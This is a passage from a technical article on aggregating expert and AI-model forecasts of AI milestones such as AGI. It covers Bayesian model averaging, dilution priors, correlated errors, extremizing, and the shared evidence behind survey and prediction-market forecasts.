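AI forecasters also influence each other directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some, but not much, weight to AI company researchers' predictions that automated AI research was coming soon, because many other researchers expected it later. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. In August, Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in AI's benefit to programmers than company surveys suggested, partly because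 he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. In their review, Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback.

Such exchanges can improve individual forecasts, but they make it harder for an analyst to tell how much separate evidence a group has. If Kokotajlo defers to Greenblatt, and Greenblatt uses METR's data, the data influence both of their forecasts. An average of the group's forecasts would still give the data roughly the right weight if everyone else had used them too. If others hadn't, the data would get more weight than equally strong evidence that only one forecaster had.

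Forecasters can also share a habit of thought. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 AI predictions that found a tendency to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year of the forecast, though they caution that the dataset was limited. If experts have this habit, they may agree with each other for decades while being wrong.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless argue that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across "independent methods", namely surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This limits how much weight the agreement deserves. Metaculus's median AGI date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and prediction markets have often updated quickly after major new models, which survey respondents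 also saw. The joint shift is good evidence that AI's progress surprised many people, but an analyst shouldn't treat it as three independent findings.

The companies' spending isn't fully separate evidence either. Sarma and colleagues consider large investments informative because investors can lose money if they are wrong. But the biggest investors often also make the most aggressive forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor.

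AI forecasters' dates differ by decades, which wouldn't happen if they had the same prior and used all the same evidence correctly. Satopää and colleagues note that people with access to the same information may use different parts of it. One expert may focus on benchmark scores while another focuses on how slowly companies adopt new tools. Combining their forecasts depends on the evidence they actually used, which is hard to learn from a list of what they have read.

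### Panels of AI models

An analyst who asks several AI models for forecasts faces the same problem. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, including the same published timelines. Averaging a hundred runs of one model reduces the random variation in its answers, but it doesn't add evidence or correct the model's consistent errors.

Different models can also lack the same evidence. If several finished training before METR published its November estimate, their forecasts won't reflect it unless the models can look it up or the analyst supplies it. The forecasts might then agree on a date that is too late. Giving every model the estimate would fix the omission, but it would also add to the evidence they share.

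The analyst can check for correlated errors on questions that have already resolved. She should use questions that resolved after the models' training ended, because Sarma and colleagues report that test questions often appear in training data. Suppose two models each get 20% of these questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4% of the questions. If both are wrong on 15%, the second model is right on only a quarter of the questions the first gets wrong. The analyst would also need many questions on varied subjects, because a single surprise about AI progress could make every model wrong on a set of related questions.

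AI models can influence human forecasts too. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the text of Sarma and colleagues' review, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. An expert who reads the review and an analyst who asks the same three models for a forecast may therefore rely on some of the same judgments, even though only one source looks human.

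## What Bayesian model averaging does when experts share evidence

Bayesian model averaging usually doesn't correct for evidence the experts share, even though it updates its weights as outcomes come in. The weights depend on how well each expert predicted compared with the others, and this comparison doesn't show who copied whom or whether the whole panel was wrong.

### Eight copies of one forecast

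Suppose eight of ten experts repeat the same trend extrapolation and the other two use historical base rates. Let the trend view match expert A from the earlier examples, with a median of 5 years, and the base-rate view match expert B, with a median of 30. The chance of arrival within ten years is 75% on the trend view and 21% on the base-rate view. If every expert gets the same weight, the trend view gets 80% of the weight and the combined chance is 64%. If each view gets the same weight, the combined chance is 48%.

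BMA multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened. The eight trend experts all gave the same probability, so

trend weight / base-rate weight = 4 × (probability under the trend view / probability under the base-rate view).

Outcomes change only the ratio in brackets. The factor of 4 comes from the number of copies, and no outcome removes it.

| Years without the milestone | Trend view's weight, starting equal per expert | Chance in the next ten years | Trend view's weight, starting equal per view | Chance in the next ten years |
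|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64% | 0.50 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 48% | 0.20 | 32% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 | 24% |

The analyst who counts experts is always 12 years behind the one who counts views. The delay would matter less with frequent data. In Geweke and Amisano's comparison of three US macroeconomic models, the best model gained on the runner-up fast enough to cancel a factor of 4 in about 17 quarters.

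*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) shows how copies of a candidate model can make BMA's forecasts worse. The eight candidates were bell curves centered on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and the true curve had the same width but was centered on 3.4. With 15 observations, adding more copies of the candidate at 4 made BMA's forecasts worse. The candidate at 3 is closer to the truth, but 15 observations would typically favor it over the candidate at 4 by only about 4.5 to 1, so four extra copies are enough to give the candidate at 4 more total weight.

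The copies had no effect on stacking, which is closely related to the optimal prediction pool, because the pool's score doesn't depend on how the analyst splits a given weight among identical candidates.

Climate scientists have the same problem because research groups share code. In *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026) built two models that were each perfect in one hemisphere and equally wrong in the other, so the best weights were 50:50. When the ensemble held ten copies of the second model, weights based on each model's own accuracy gave the first about 1/11 of the total. Weights fitted to the accuracy of the whole ensemble still gave half to the first model and half to the ten copies combined. But fitting such weights requires many past observations, which AI milestones don't provide.

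An equally weighted linear pool has the same problem as BMA, and because its weights never change, the trend view would always keep 80% of the weight. The median favors the trend view even more. With eight experts at 75% and two at 21%, the median is 75%, the same as it would be without the two base-rate experts.

### Dilution priors

Outcomes can't remove the extra weight that copies start with, so the analyst has to remove it from the prior. *Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) recommends spreading the prior evenly over groups of similar models rather than over individual models, so that a new copy takes weight only from models in its own group.

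One version makes each model's prior weight proportional to the sum of its distances from the others. Three equally distant models each get a third of the weight. If two of them become identical, their weights fall to a quarter each and the remaining model gets half.

In the panel of ten, let d be the distance between the two views. Each of the eight trend experts is at distance d from the two base-rate experts, for a total of 2d. Each base-rate expert is at distance d from the eight trend experts, for a total of 8d. Weights proportional to these totals are 6.25% for each trend expert and 25% for each base-rate expert, so each view gets half the weight.

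The rule is less exact with three views. If eight experts extrapolate the trend, one uses base rates and one expects a breakthrough, and the views are equally far apart, the trend view gets 47% and the others 26% each.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, use a correction that would give each of these views a third. They divide a climate model's performance weight by

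1 + Σⱼ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ)²],

where the sum covers all the other models, Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and σ determines how close two models must be to count as similar. An identical model adds 1 to the total, and a very distant one adds almost nothing. In the panel with two views, each trend expert's weight is divided by 8 and each base-rate expert's by 2, so both views again get half.

Real forecasts are rarely identical, so the result depends on σ. If σ is too small, even near-copies count as independent, and if it is too large, every expert counts as a copy of every other. Either way, the experts get equal weights again and the trend view goes back to 80%.

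Brunner and colleagues set σ using repeated runs of the same climate model. They also checked that their measure grouped models with a known common ancestry. An AI survey could ask the same experts the same question twice and use the typical change in their answers as a minimum for σ. Smaller differences between two experts would not be evidence that they think differently.

### Who counts as a copy

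The similarity of experts' forecasts is a poor guide to whether they copied each other. One expert might reach a median of 2035 from hardware costs and another from visits to AI laboratories. Two others might use the same model but reach dates twenty years apart because they disagree about one input. According to Grusdt and colleagues, even full information about where models came from would not settle whether they are independent, because independence has no unique definition. Some climate researchers do the opposite of dilution and give more weight to models near the average, because they take agreement as a sign of reliability.

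Either approach can be right, depending on how the experts came to agree. Suppose one of the two views is correct, both are equally likely beforehand, and each expert has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one. If all ten chose independently, an eight-to-two split favors the trend view by (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11 to 1, so its weight should be 92%. If eight adopted one colleague's view and two adopted another's, the panel contains only two independent choices, one for each view, and the weight should be 50%. Equal weight per expert gives the trend view 80% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

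An analyst should therefore dilute the weights of experts who inherited a view, but not those of experts who chose it after examining the alternatives. Many experts will have done some of both. A weight between 50% and 92% would then be reasonable, but the analyst can't tell from the forecasts alone where in that range it should be.

Dilution is also unsuitable for comparing two models directly, George warns, because their relative strength shouldn't depend on whether anyone is considering a third. A base-rate expert with a weight of 25% is therefore not necessarily four times as credible as a trend expert with a weight of 6.25%.

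### Experts who know different things

*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes BMA as "soft model selection" because it assumes that exactly one candidate is true. This assumption suits rival hypotheses, but experts who have different evidence about the same world can all be right.

Suppose an AI project succeeds if it has at least two of three things: enough chips, enough data and a good training method. Each is present half the time, independently of the others. Three experts forecast many such projects, and each can observe only one factor, different from the other experts'. An expert correctly gives a project a 75% chance of success if her factor is present and 25% if it is absent. Each expert is on the right side of 50% for three-quarters of the projects, and the majority is on the right side for all of them.

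Each time one expert is right and another is wrong, BMA triples the odds in favor of the first. If one expert has been right five more times than each of her colleagues, the odds in her favor over each of them are 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and she has 99% of the weight. Over a hundred projects, chance alone can easily produce such a lead. BMA then follows her rather than the majority, and gives only about a 25% chance to a project that lacks her factor but has the other two, although such a project is certain to succeed.

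An analyst who relied on one of these experts would have an average log score of −0.56. An equally weighted linear pool would score −0.48, and someone who knew all three factors would score 0, the best possible. The linear pool does better than BMA here because it keeps weight on every expert, but it doesn't combine their separate information. When all three experts say 75%, success is certain, but the pool still gives it 75%. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that linear pools suit redundant information better than information from independent sources.

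The example adapts one of Minka's, in which a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. As BMA gets more data, it moves its weight to one circle, so its accuracy falls. This would happen eventually even if the circles' error rates differed only slightly, such as 20% and 19.99%.

Durham and Geweke's 42 models of stock returns provide a real test, because they drew on three sources of information about how volatile the market would be: past daily returns, price movements within the day and option prices. Log scores for 4,596 trading days, measured relative to the weakest model, were:

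| Forecast | Log score |
|---|---|
| BMA | 203.7 |
| Best single model, chosen with hindsight | 206.9 |
| Equal weight per model | 231.0 |
| Equal weight per source of information | 233.9 |
| Optimal pool, re-estimated every day | 238.4 |

After mid-2000, BMA gave almost no weight to the models that used option prices. By the end of the period, the optimal pool gave 17% to these models, 43% to those that used daily returns, and 41% to those that used movements within the day. Weighting each source equally also did slightly better than weighting each model equally. Two sources had 18 models each and the third had 6, so this was a mild case of the duplicate problem.

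These are still linear pools of the models' separate forecasts. Durham and Geweke note that other researchers have built single models that use several of the sources, and suggest that adding such models to the pool might improve it further. An expert panel could similarly include forecasts from people who had seen everyone's evidence.

### When every expert is wrong

BMA weights also change little when an outcome surprises all the experts about equally. Suppose three experts with equal weights extrapolate the same trend and give probabilities of 2%, 2.5% and 3% that it will break. If it does break, their new weights are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40.

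The weights would be the same if the probabilities had been 20%, 25% and 30%, because only their ratios matter. The average probability of 2.5% is strong evidence that something is wrong with the panel's shared assumptions. BMA divides by this average to make the weights sum to one, so the result doesn't reflect that evidence.

The 2008 financial crisis worsened the forecasts of all three US macroeconomic models in this way. Geweke and Amisano report average log scores between −4.5 and −4.8 per quarter for 1985–2007, and between −8.9 and −9.1 for 2008 to late 2010. Over those last 11 quarters, each model's total was 46 to 49 points worse than at its earlier pace, but the totals differed by less than 2 points. As a result, the odds in favor of the factor model over the DSGE model fell only from about 9 million to 1 to 1.7 million to 1. BMA kept nearly all its weight on the factor model, even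 though that model had the worst average score of the three in both periods.

One remedy is to add a candidate that represents a break in the trend. Suppose the analyst gives it a starting weight of 5% and it assigns 30% to the surprising outcome. One surprise raises its weight to 39%, and a second with the same probabilities raises it to 88%. But she has to specify this candidate in advance, including what it predicts after the break, which is hard to do for a failure that nobody on the panel expects. A simpler precaution is to record the combined forecast's log score. If the score is much worse than the forecast implied it would be, she should doubt the whole panel, whatever the weights are.

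Experts can also change their forecasts after a surprise, which changes the combined forecast. But if they all replace the trend that failed with the same new one, the panel is just as vulnerable to the next surprise.

### When the experts really are rivals

BMA's assumptions fit much better when experts have the same data but disagree about which causal theory explains them. Suppose two experts both gave a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, then read the same reports. One thinks current methods will be enough and now says 90%. The other thinks AI needs a breakthrough and now says 60%. If one of the theories is right and they are equally likely, the combined probability is 75%, which is the BMA forecast.

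A rule that adds up evidence would treat each expert's move away from 20% as separate information. With a 20% starting point, the log-odds formula gives odds of 9 × 1.5/0.25 = 54 to 1, or 98%. This is higher than either expert's forecast, although both experts have the same information. Replacing the 20% with the probability that the shared reports justify wouldn't solve the problem, because the experts disagree about what that probability is.

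New evidence can then show which theory is better, as BMA requires. If the first theory gives an 80% chance that AI will pass a particular test within two years and the second gives 20%, a pass raises the first theory's weight from 0.50 to 0.80, and a failure lowers it to 0.20. With enough such tests, BMA will give nearly all the weight to one theory, which is good if that theory is true.

*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) compared BMA with stacking in experiments where one candidate was clearly better than the other. Both methods settled on the better candidate, but BMA's forecasts were slightly better, which supports using BMA in this situation.

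Yao and colleagues found that BMA can do badly even when the true model is among the candidates, but they attribute this to its sensitivity to assumptions about unknown parameters, and experts' stated distributions have no unknown parameters. BMA still depends on which theories are listed. Durham and Geweke recommend it for forecasters who strongly believe that one of the candidates is the true process, and few people could say that about two one-sentence theories of AI progress.

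### Reading the rationales

An analyst can sometimes tell which kind of disagreement experts have from their written rationales, but not from their probabilities alone. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Their review groups the disagreements around three issues: the limits of current AI methods, how fast capabilities will improve, and how fast AI will transform society.

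A useful test is whether one expert would change her forecast after learning what another knows. If an expert writes in her rationale that an unreleased model completed a month-long project, most others would probably want to take that into account, so it is evidence to add. If two experts both cite METR's time horizon, but one expects the trend to continue and the other thinks the test tasks are too tidy to represent real jobs, they disagree about theory, and BMA is more suitable.

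Many rationales contain both kinds of disagreement. Kokotajlo's spring 2026 revision, for example, reflected both new METR data and a lower threshold for an automated coder. Other forecasters could have used the data without accepting the threshold, but an analyst who sees only his revised date can't separate the two changes.

Survey organizers could distinguish missing evidence from disagreement about theory by showing each expert the others' rationales and asking for a new forecast. Experts who were missing evidence should revise their forecasts, while those who disagree about theory may not. But distrust can also keep forecasts from converging, as it may have in the 2022 tournament.

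Organizers could also ask each expert for a forecast that assumes the other's theory is right. If the expert who says 60% would say 90% assuming current methods are enough, the two disagree about which theory is right, not about what it implies. It could also help to ask experts to predict each other's forecasts, as Frongillo and colleagues propose. An expert who predicts a colleague's answer accurately but still disagrees with it has probably considered most of the colleague's evidence.

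Rationales can mislead, because people leave out what they consider obvious and may write their reasons only after choosing a number. An expert who doesn't mention METR may still have relied on it. If the analyst can't tell which kind of disagreement it is, she can calculate the forecast both ways. For the two experts who said 90% and 60%, this gives 75% and 98%, and many decisions would be the same at either figure.

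## Combination rules that allow for shared evidence

An analyst who knows that the experts share some of their evidence can use one of several rules that fall between averaging their forecasts and adding up all their updates. Most of these rules require her to know how much the experts share, which she can try to learn from their past errors, from the forecasts themselves or by asking the experts more questions.

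### Experts with correlated errors

In the supra-Bayesian approach, the decision-maker treats the experts' forecasts as data. *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) traces the approach to work by Winkler and Morris in the 1960s and 1970s. Economists were slow to adopt it because the experts' errors are hard to model. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) made this manageable by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution.

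Suppose expert i's best estimate of the milestone date is mᵢ = T + eᵢ, where T is the true date and eᵢ is an error that averages zero. Let C be the matrix of the errors' variances and covariances. If the decision-maker has no strong opinion of her own, her distribution for T is normal, with

mean = w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ, where w = C⁻¹1 / (1′C⁻¹1), and variance = 1 / (1′C⁻¹1).

Here **1** is a column of ones. These weights apply to dates, not probabilities. They also minimize the variance of the combined error.

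If every expert's error has the same standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the weights are equal and the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent experts would give the same precision. The answer is

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

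With 20 experts, errors of 10 years and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the combined error is √(100 × 10.5/20), or 7.2 years. If the errors were independent, it would be 2.2 years. The panel is only as accurate as 1.9 independent experts, and adding more experts with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ = 2.

*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) confirms that another correlated expert usually adds very little. A 21st expert like the others would reduce the panel's error from 7.25 years to 7.24. With the best weight, an outsider whose errors were independent of the panel's would reduce it to 6.5 years, even if her error were 15 years, compared with 10 for each panelist.

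Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. If errors had a correlation of 0.82, no panel, however large, would be equivalent to more than about 1.2 independent experts. But forecasts can be highly correlated even when their errors are not, because good forecasters agree partly by being right. If two forecasters' errors are independent and vary as much as the quantity they are forecasting, their forecasts still have a correlation of 0.5.

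Broomell and Budescu model each expert's estimate as a weighted average of the available indicators, plus random error. Suppose the random error is zero and benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.8 with AI companies' revenue. If one expert uses only benchmarks and another uses only revenue, their estimates will also have a correlation of 0.8. If both experts use both indicators, but one gives benchmarks two-thirds of the weight and the other gives revenue two-thirds, the correlation rises to 0.98. Experts can therefore disagree about which indicator matters most and still make nearly the same errors.

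No one can measure the correlation between errors in AGI dates before AGI arrives, and the experts' disagreement can't be used to estimate it. Each expert's error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part shifts every date by the same amount, so only the private part makes the dates differ. The three panels below each have 20 experts and look identical to someone who sees only their dates.

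| Each expert's error (years) | Correlation | Spread of the experts' dates (years) | Error of the average (years) | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 1.1 |

An analyst with no reason to distinguish between the experts would weight all three panels equally. For AI milestones, the model is therefore more useful for deciding how wide the combined distribution should be than for choosing its center. A normal distribution also suits milestone dates poorly, because their distribution has a long right tail and the milestone may never occur.

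### When a weight turns negative

If the experts aren't equally accurate, the best weight on one of them can be negative. For two experts, the weight on the first is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

which is below zero when ρ is greater than σ₂/σ₁. Suppose the first expert's errors are 15 years, the second's are 10 and the correlation is 0.8. The weights are −0.24 and 1.24. If the first expert says 2050 and the second says 2040, the combined date is about 2038, which is earlier than either.

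This makes sense if the same mistake affects both experts, but the first one more. The first expert's later date then suggests that the mistake has made both dates too late. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, point out that negative weights are useful in this situation because no ordinary average can correct an error that every forecast shares.

In this example, however, the negative weight only reduces the error from 10 years, for the second expert alone, to 9.8. If the correlation is really 0.6, the same weights give an error of 10.6 years, and the first expert should have had a weight of +0.07. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, identify this instability as an important reason why weights that allow for accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice.

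Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which makes the weights more stable. Radchenko and colleagues instead chose the cutoff for negative weights from past data and tested this on the European Central Bank's survey. Their method improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for growth and more than 20% for unemployment.

Another way to reduce the instability is to estimate fewer numbers. Twenty experts form 190 pairs, each with its own correlation. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes using a single correlation for every pair while still allowing the experts to differ in skill. This method did better than the alternatives on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with limited historical data. It suits LEAP's short-run questions better than questions about AGI, for which there are no past errors.

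### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from the starting probability to make up for private evidence that averaging dilutes. If L₀ is the starting log-odds and L̄ is the experts' average log-odds, the extremized forecast is

L = L₀ + d × (L̄ − L₀),

where d is the extremizing factor. If the experts' evidence is all private and conditionally independent, d should equal the number of experts. If they share all of it, d should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. For the five experts who started at 20% and all said 60% after reading the same report, the right factor is 1.9.

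Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked which factor is safest for an analyst who doesn't know how much the experts share. They measured a forecast by how much it reduces the squared error of the starting forecast, as a share of the reduction possible with everyone's evidence. In one of their examples, the experts' signals are either all identical or all independent, and the analyst doesn't know which. The results for five experts are:

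| Extremizing factor | All evidence shared | All evidence private |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 100% | 36% |
| 1.67 | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | −1,500% | 100% |

An extremizing factor of 1.67 gives the best worst-case performance. A factor of 5 is exactly right if the experts' evidence is private, but if the evidence is shared, it produces a far worse forecast than ignoring the experts would. Extremizing too little harms the forecast much less.

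Neyman and Roughgarden also proved guarantees for when the experts' evidence is substitutable in a fairly strong sense. With five experts, trusting one at random achieves at least 20% of the possible improvement, averaging at least 34%, and extremizing at least 41%. The extremizing factor they recommend approaches √3, or about 1.7, as the panel grows. But the extremizing figures assume that the analyst knows the starting forecast. If she doesn't, no rule can guarantee more than 36%, which is only slightly better than averaging.

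Analysts rarely agree on a starting probability for an AI milestone, and their choice can change even the direction of the adjustment. Suppose a panel's average chance of arrival by 2035 is 30%. With a factor of 1.5, an analyst who starts from 10% raises this to 46%, while one who starts from 50% lowers it to 22%.

Starting from 50% in every year also narrows a full distribution around its median, which stays fixed. If the pooled CDF levels off at 90%, leaving 10% for "never", a factor of √3 raises the 90% to 98% and cuts "never" to 2%, although nobody has offered new evidence that the milestone is possible. To avoid this, the analyst needs a separate starting probability for each year.

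Satopää and colleagues report that extremizing generally improved average forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasts of international events. Averages from teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, which the researchers attribute to the teams' extensive knowledge and close collaboration. Averages from forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less.

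AI experts who follow METR and read each other's forecasts share about as much evidence as those teams, which supports a factor close to 1. An analyst could instead fit the factor to resolved questions, but some factor chosen in hindsight will improve almost any set of past forecasts. If the questions all depended on the same surprise about AI progress, the fitted factor would mostly reflect that surprise.

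### Estimating how much evidence overlaps

Satopää and colleagues developed a model that uses the forecasts to estimate how much the experts' evidence overlaps. It treats all the information that would settle a question as many small pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each expert sees the sum of a fraction δ of the pieces, and any two experts have a fraction λ of their pieces in common.

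The model works with probits instead of log-odds. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard normal curve with that much probability below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 60% becomes 0.25. To combine n forecasts, the analyst multiplies the average probit by

k√(1 − δ) / √(1 − kδ), where k = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ).

The formula for k is the same as the one for the effective number of experts, with overlap in place of correlation. Suppose five experts all say 60%, and each has used a tenth of the information:

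| Overlap between any two experts | Effective number of experts | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 60% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 67% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 78% |
| 0% | 5.0 | 96% |

Most of the increase comes at low levels of overlap, so the model supports only a modest adjustment if AI experts share more than half of their evidence.

The analyst can estimate δ and λ even from a single question. Forecasts far from 50% suggest that the experts know a lot, and similar forecasts suggest that they know the same things. Satopää and colleagues tried this on 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 events. The model's average Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the ordinary average and 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds (lower is better). Always forecasting the overall frequency would have scored 0.152. The model starts from 50% and moves low probabilities closer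 to zero, which may have helped because only 23 of the events happened.

Estimates of overlap in the experts' evidence can easily mislead when they come from a single question. If five experts agree because their separate evidence happens to be equally strong, the model treats their evidence as completely shared and leaves the forecast at 60%. If they disagree because they interpreted the question differently, the model treats that disagreement as private evidence and extremizes too much.

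The model also can't explain the surveys in which some AI researchers are almost certain of automation by 2100 and others are almost certain it won't happen. Two experts who each use 75% of the relevant information must share at least two-thirds of their evidence, so well-calibrated experts who are that confident should rarely contradict each other.

A long series of forecasts from the same people would give better estimates of how much evidence they share, because experts with shared evidence should revise their forecasts together. LEAP surveys its panel repeatedly, but the Forecasting Research Institute collected its first updates to an earlier question only in the spring 2026 round. One revision per expert isn't enough to estimate hundreds of overlaps. If LEAP repeated its AGI question every few months, the analyst could at least see which experts revise together, though experts who copy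 each other would also show this pattern.

### Asking experts to predict each other

Experts often know what their colleagues have read, so an analyst can ask each of them to predict the others' average answer. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) lists several methods that use such predictions, including one by Palley and Soll (2019). An early example is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

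To see how predictions can reveal shared evidence, suppose 20 experts have all seen the same estimate of a milestone date, and each has also made a private one. All 21 estimates have independent errors of about 14 years. Each expert reports the average of the shared estimate and her own, so each report has an error of 10 years, and the errors of any two reports have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the reports gives the shared estimate half the weight, although it is no more accurate than any of the private ones. That average has an error of 7.2 years, whereas an equal average of all 21 estimates would have an error of 3.1.

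An expert who predicts her colleagues' average knows the shared estimate s but not their private ones. Her best guess for those is her own report, mᵢ, so she predicts ½s + ½mᵢ. If m is the average report and g is the average prediction, then g = ½s + ½m, and the analyst can recover the shared estimate:

s = 2g − m.

If the average report is 2045 and the average prediction is 2042.5, the shared estimate is 2040. The reports lie halfway between the shared estimate and the private estimates, so the private estimates average 2050. Weighting the 21 estimates equally gives a combined date between 2049 and 2050. This is later than the average report because every expert moved toward the earlier shared estimate.

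This works only if the experts know what evidence they share and allow for it correctly. If they overestimate how much their colleagues think like them, and predict 2044 on average, the combined date falls to about 2047. The correction depends on a gap of a year or two between the average report and the average prediction, and the errors from careless answers could easily be larger than that.

LEAP has asked a question that looks similar but provides different information. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this isn't the same as asking how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 60% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. She would predict that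 58% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another panelist could give the same figure because she is certain that progress will be borderline and will split the panel.

These answers also don't show what panelists think their colleagues believe now. A panelist may think the others are underestimating AI today but will recognize rapid progress when they see it. The organizers can score the answers in 2030, but they can't use them to separate shared evidence from private evidence. To do that, LEAP would have to ask each panelist for her own probability and for the average probability she expects the others to give in the same survey. This would add only one short question per milestone.

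### Learning corrections from repeated outcomes

Bayesian predictive synthesis, associated with McAlinn and West, extends the supra-Bayesian approach to forecasters who report full distributions. Aastveit and colleagues describe the general idea with the formula

p(y) = ∫ p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) p(x₁, …, xₙ) dx,

where y is the outcome and each xᵢ is a possible value drawn from forecaster i's distribution. The first term in the integral describes how the outcome tends to relate to the forecasters' values. One choice is a regression,

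y = a + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + ε.

The constant a corrects a bias that all the forecasters share. If inflation forecasts are consistently half a point too high, the constant moves toward −0.5, a correction that neither a linear pool nor BMA could make by reweighting the forecasters. The weights, which can drift over time, allow for differences in skill and for overlap, and the random term ε allows for the possibility that everyone is wrong.

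The analyst has to estimate all these quantities from outcomes. This is feasible for the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, which yields many outcomes. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so any correction estimated from it will come too late to improve the forecasts.

She could try to learn the experts' biases from nearer questions, but she would have to decide how to apply those biases to the AGI date. Suppose the longest 80% time horizon reaches 14 hours at the end of 2026, as the earlier extrapolation implies, while LEAP's median expert predicted 3.4. The forecast would be two doublings too low, which at the recent pace is about seven months of progress. Making the median AGI date of 2050 seven months earlier would hardly change it. But the experts expected the horizon to double only 1.2 times from its starting point of 1.5 hours, and it would have doubled 3.2 times. If they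 underestimate the speed of all AI progress by the same factor, the 24 years to AGI become 9, which moves the date to about 2035. She can't tell from the time horizon data which correction is right.

### When the correlation is unknown

Some researchers look for rules that do reasonably well whatever evidence the experts share. Chen and colleagues measure a rule by its worst-case regret, which is how much its expected squared error can exceed that of someone who knows all the experts' evidence and how it fits together. A regret of 0.0256 is the same as missing that person's forecast by 16 percentage points every time.

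If the experts' evidence can be related in any way, the lowest worst-case regret is 0.25, which an analyst can achieve by ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50%. No method can guarantee lower regret because in some cases, such as Alice and Bob's two numbers, the experts' evidence determines the answer only when combined.

Modest assumptions improve the guarantee about tenfold. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) studied two experts whose evidence is conditionally independent given the outcome. One of their rules, which has a worst-case regret of 0.026, takes the average of the two forecasts as the starting probability and then adds up the experts' updates. For forecasts of 60% and 80%, the starting probability is 70% and the combined forecast is 72%. When the experts agree, at 60% for example, the combined forecast is always the same as theirs rather than more confident.

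Chen and colleagues replaced this assumption with one that suits AI milestones better. In their model, a hidden state determines the probability of the event but not whether it happens. For example, AI might be on a fast path, where a milestone has a 70% chance of happening by 2035, or a slow path, where it has a 20% chance. The experts have independent evidence about the path, and the analyst doesn't know either probability.

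A weighted sum of the two experts' log-odds has a worst-case regret of 0.0255 in this model, and no rule can get below 0.0234. The older rules tested all had regrets above 0.03. The differences between the rules are small compared with the gap between any of them and 0.25, so the independence of the experts' evidence about the path matters most. That evidence isn't independent if they all learned about the path from METR. The results cover only two experts and two possible states.

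A related result from 2025 shows how much a rule can lose by guarding against every possibility. According to Chen and colleagues, Arieli and coauthors considered a large group of advisers who each recommend one of two actions. Under several definitions of robustness, the only optimal rule is to follow one adviser chosen at random. Few agencies would accept this rule, since it gives no extra credit to an action that most advisers recommend.

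Levy and Razin (2022) study a less extreme problem, in which the analyst understands each source separately but is uncertain how they are correlated. She could calculate the combined forecast for each plausible amount of shared evidence and check whether the decision changes. Take the earlier safeguard, which is worth buying if the chance of AGI by 2040 is above 20%, and suppose the agency's experts started at 5% and now average 15%. The combined forecast passes 20% once the extremizing factor exceeds 1.3, so even a little private evidence would justify the purchase. If the experts had started at 12%, the factor would have to exceed 2.4, and the agency would need much better evidence that they had worked independently.

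### Pooling in groups

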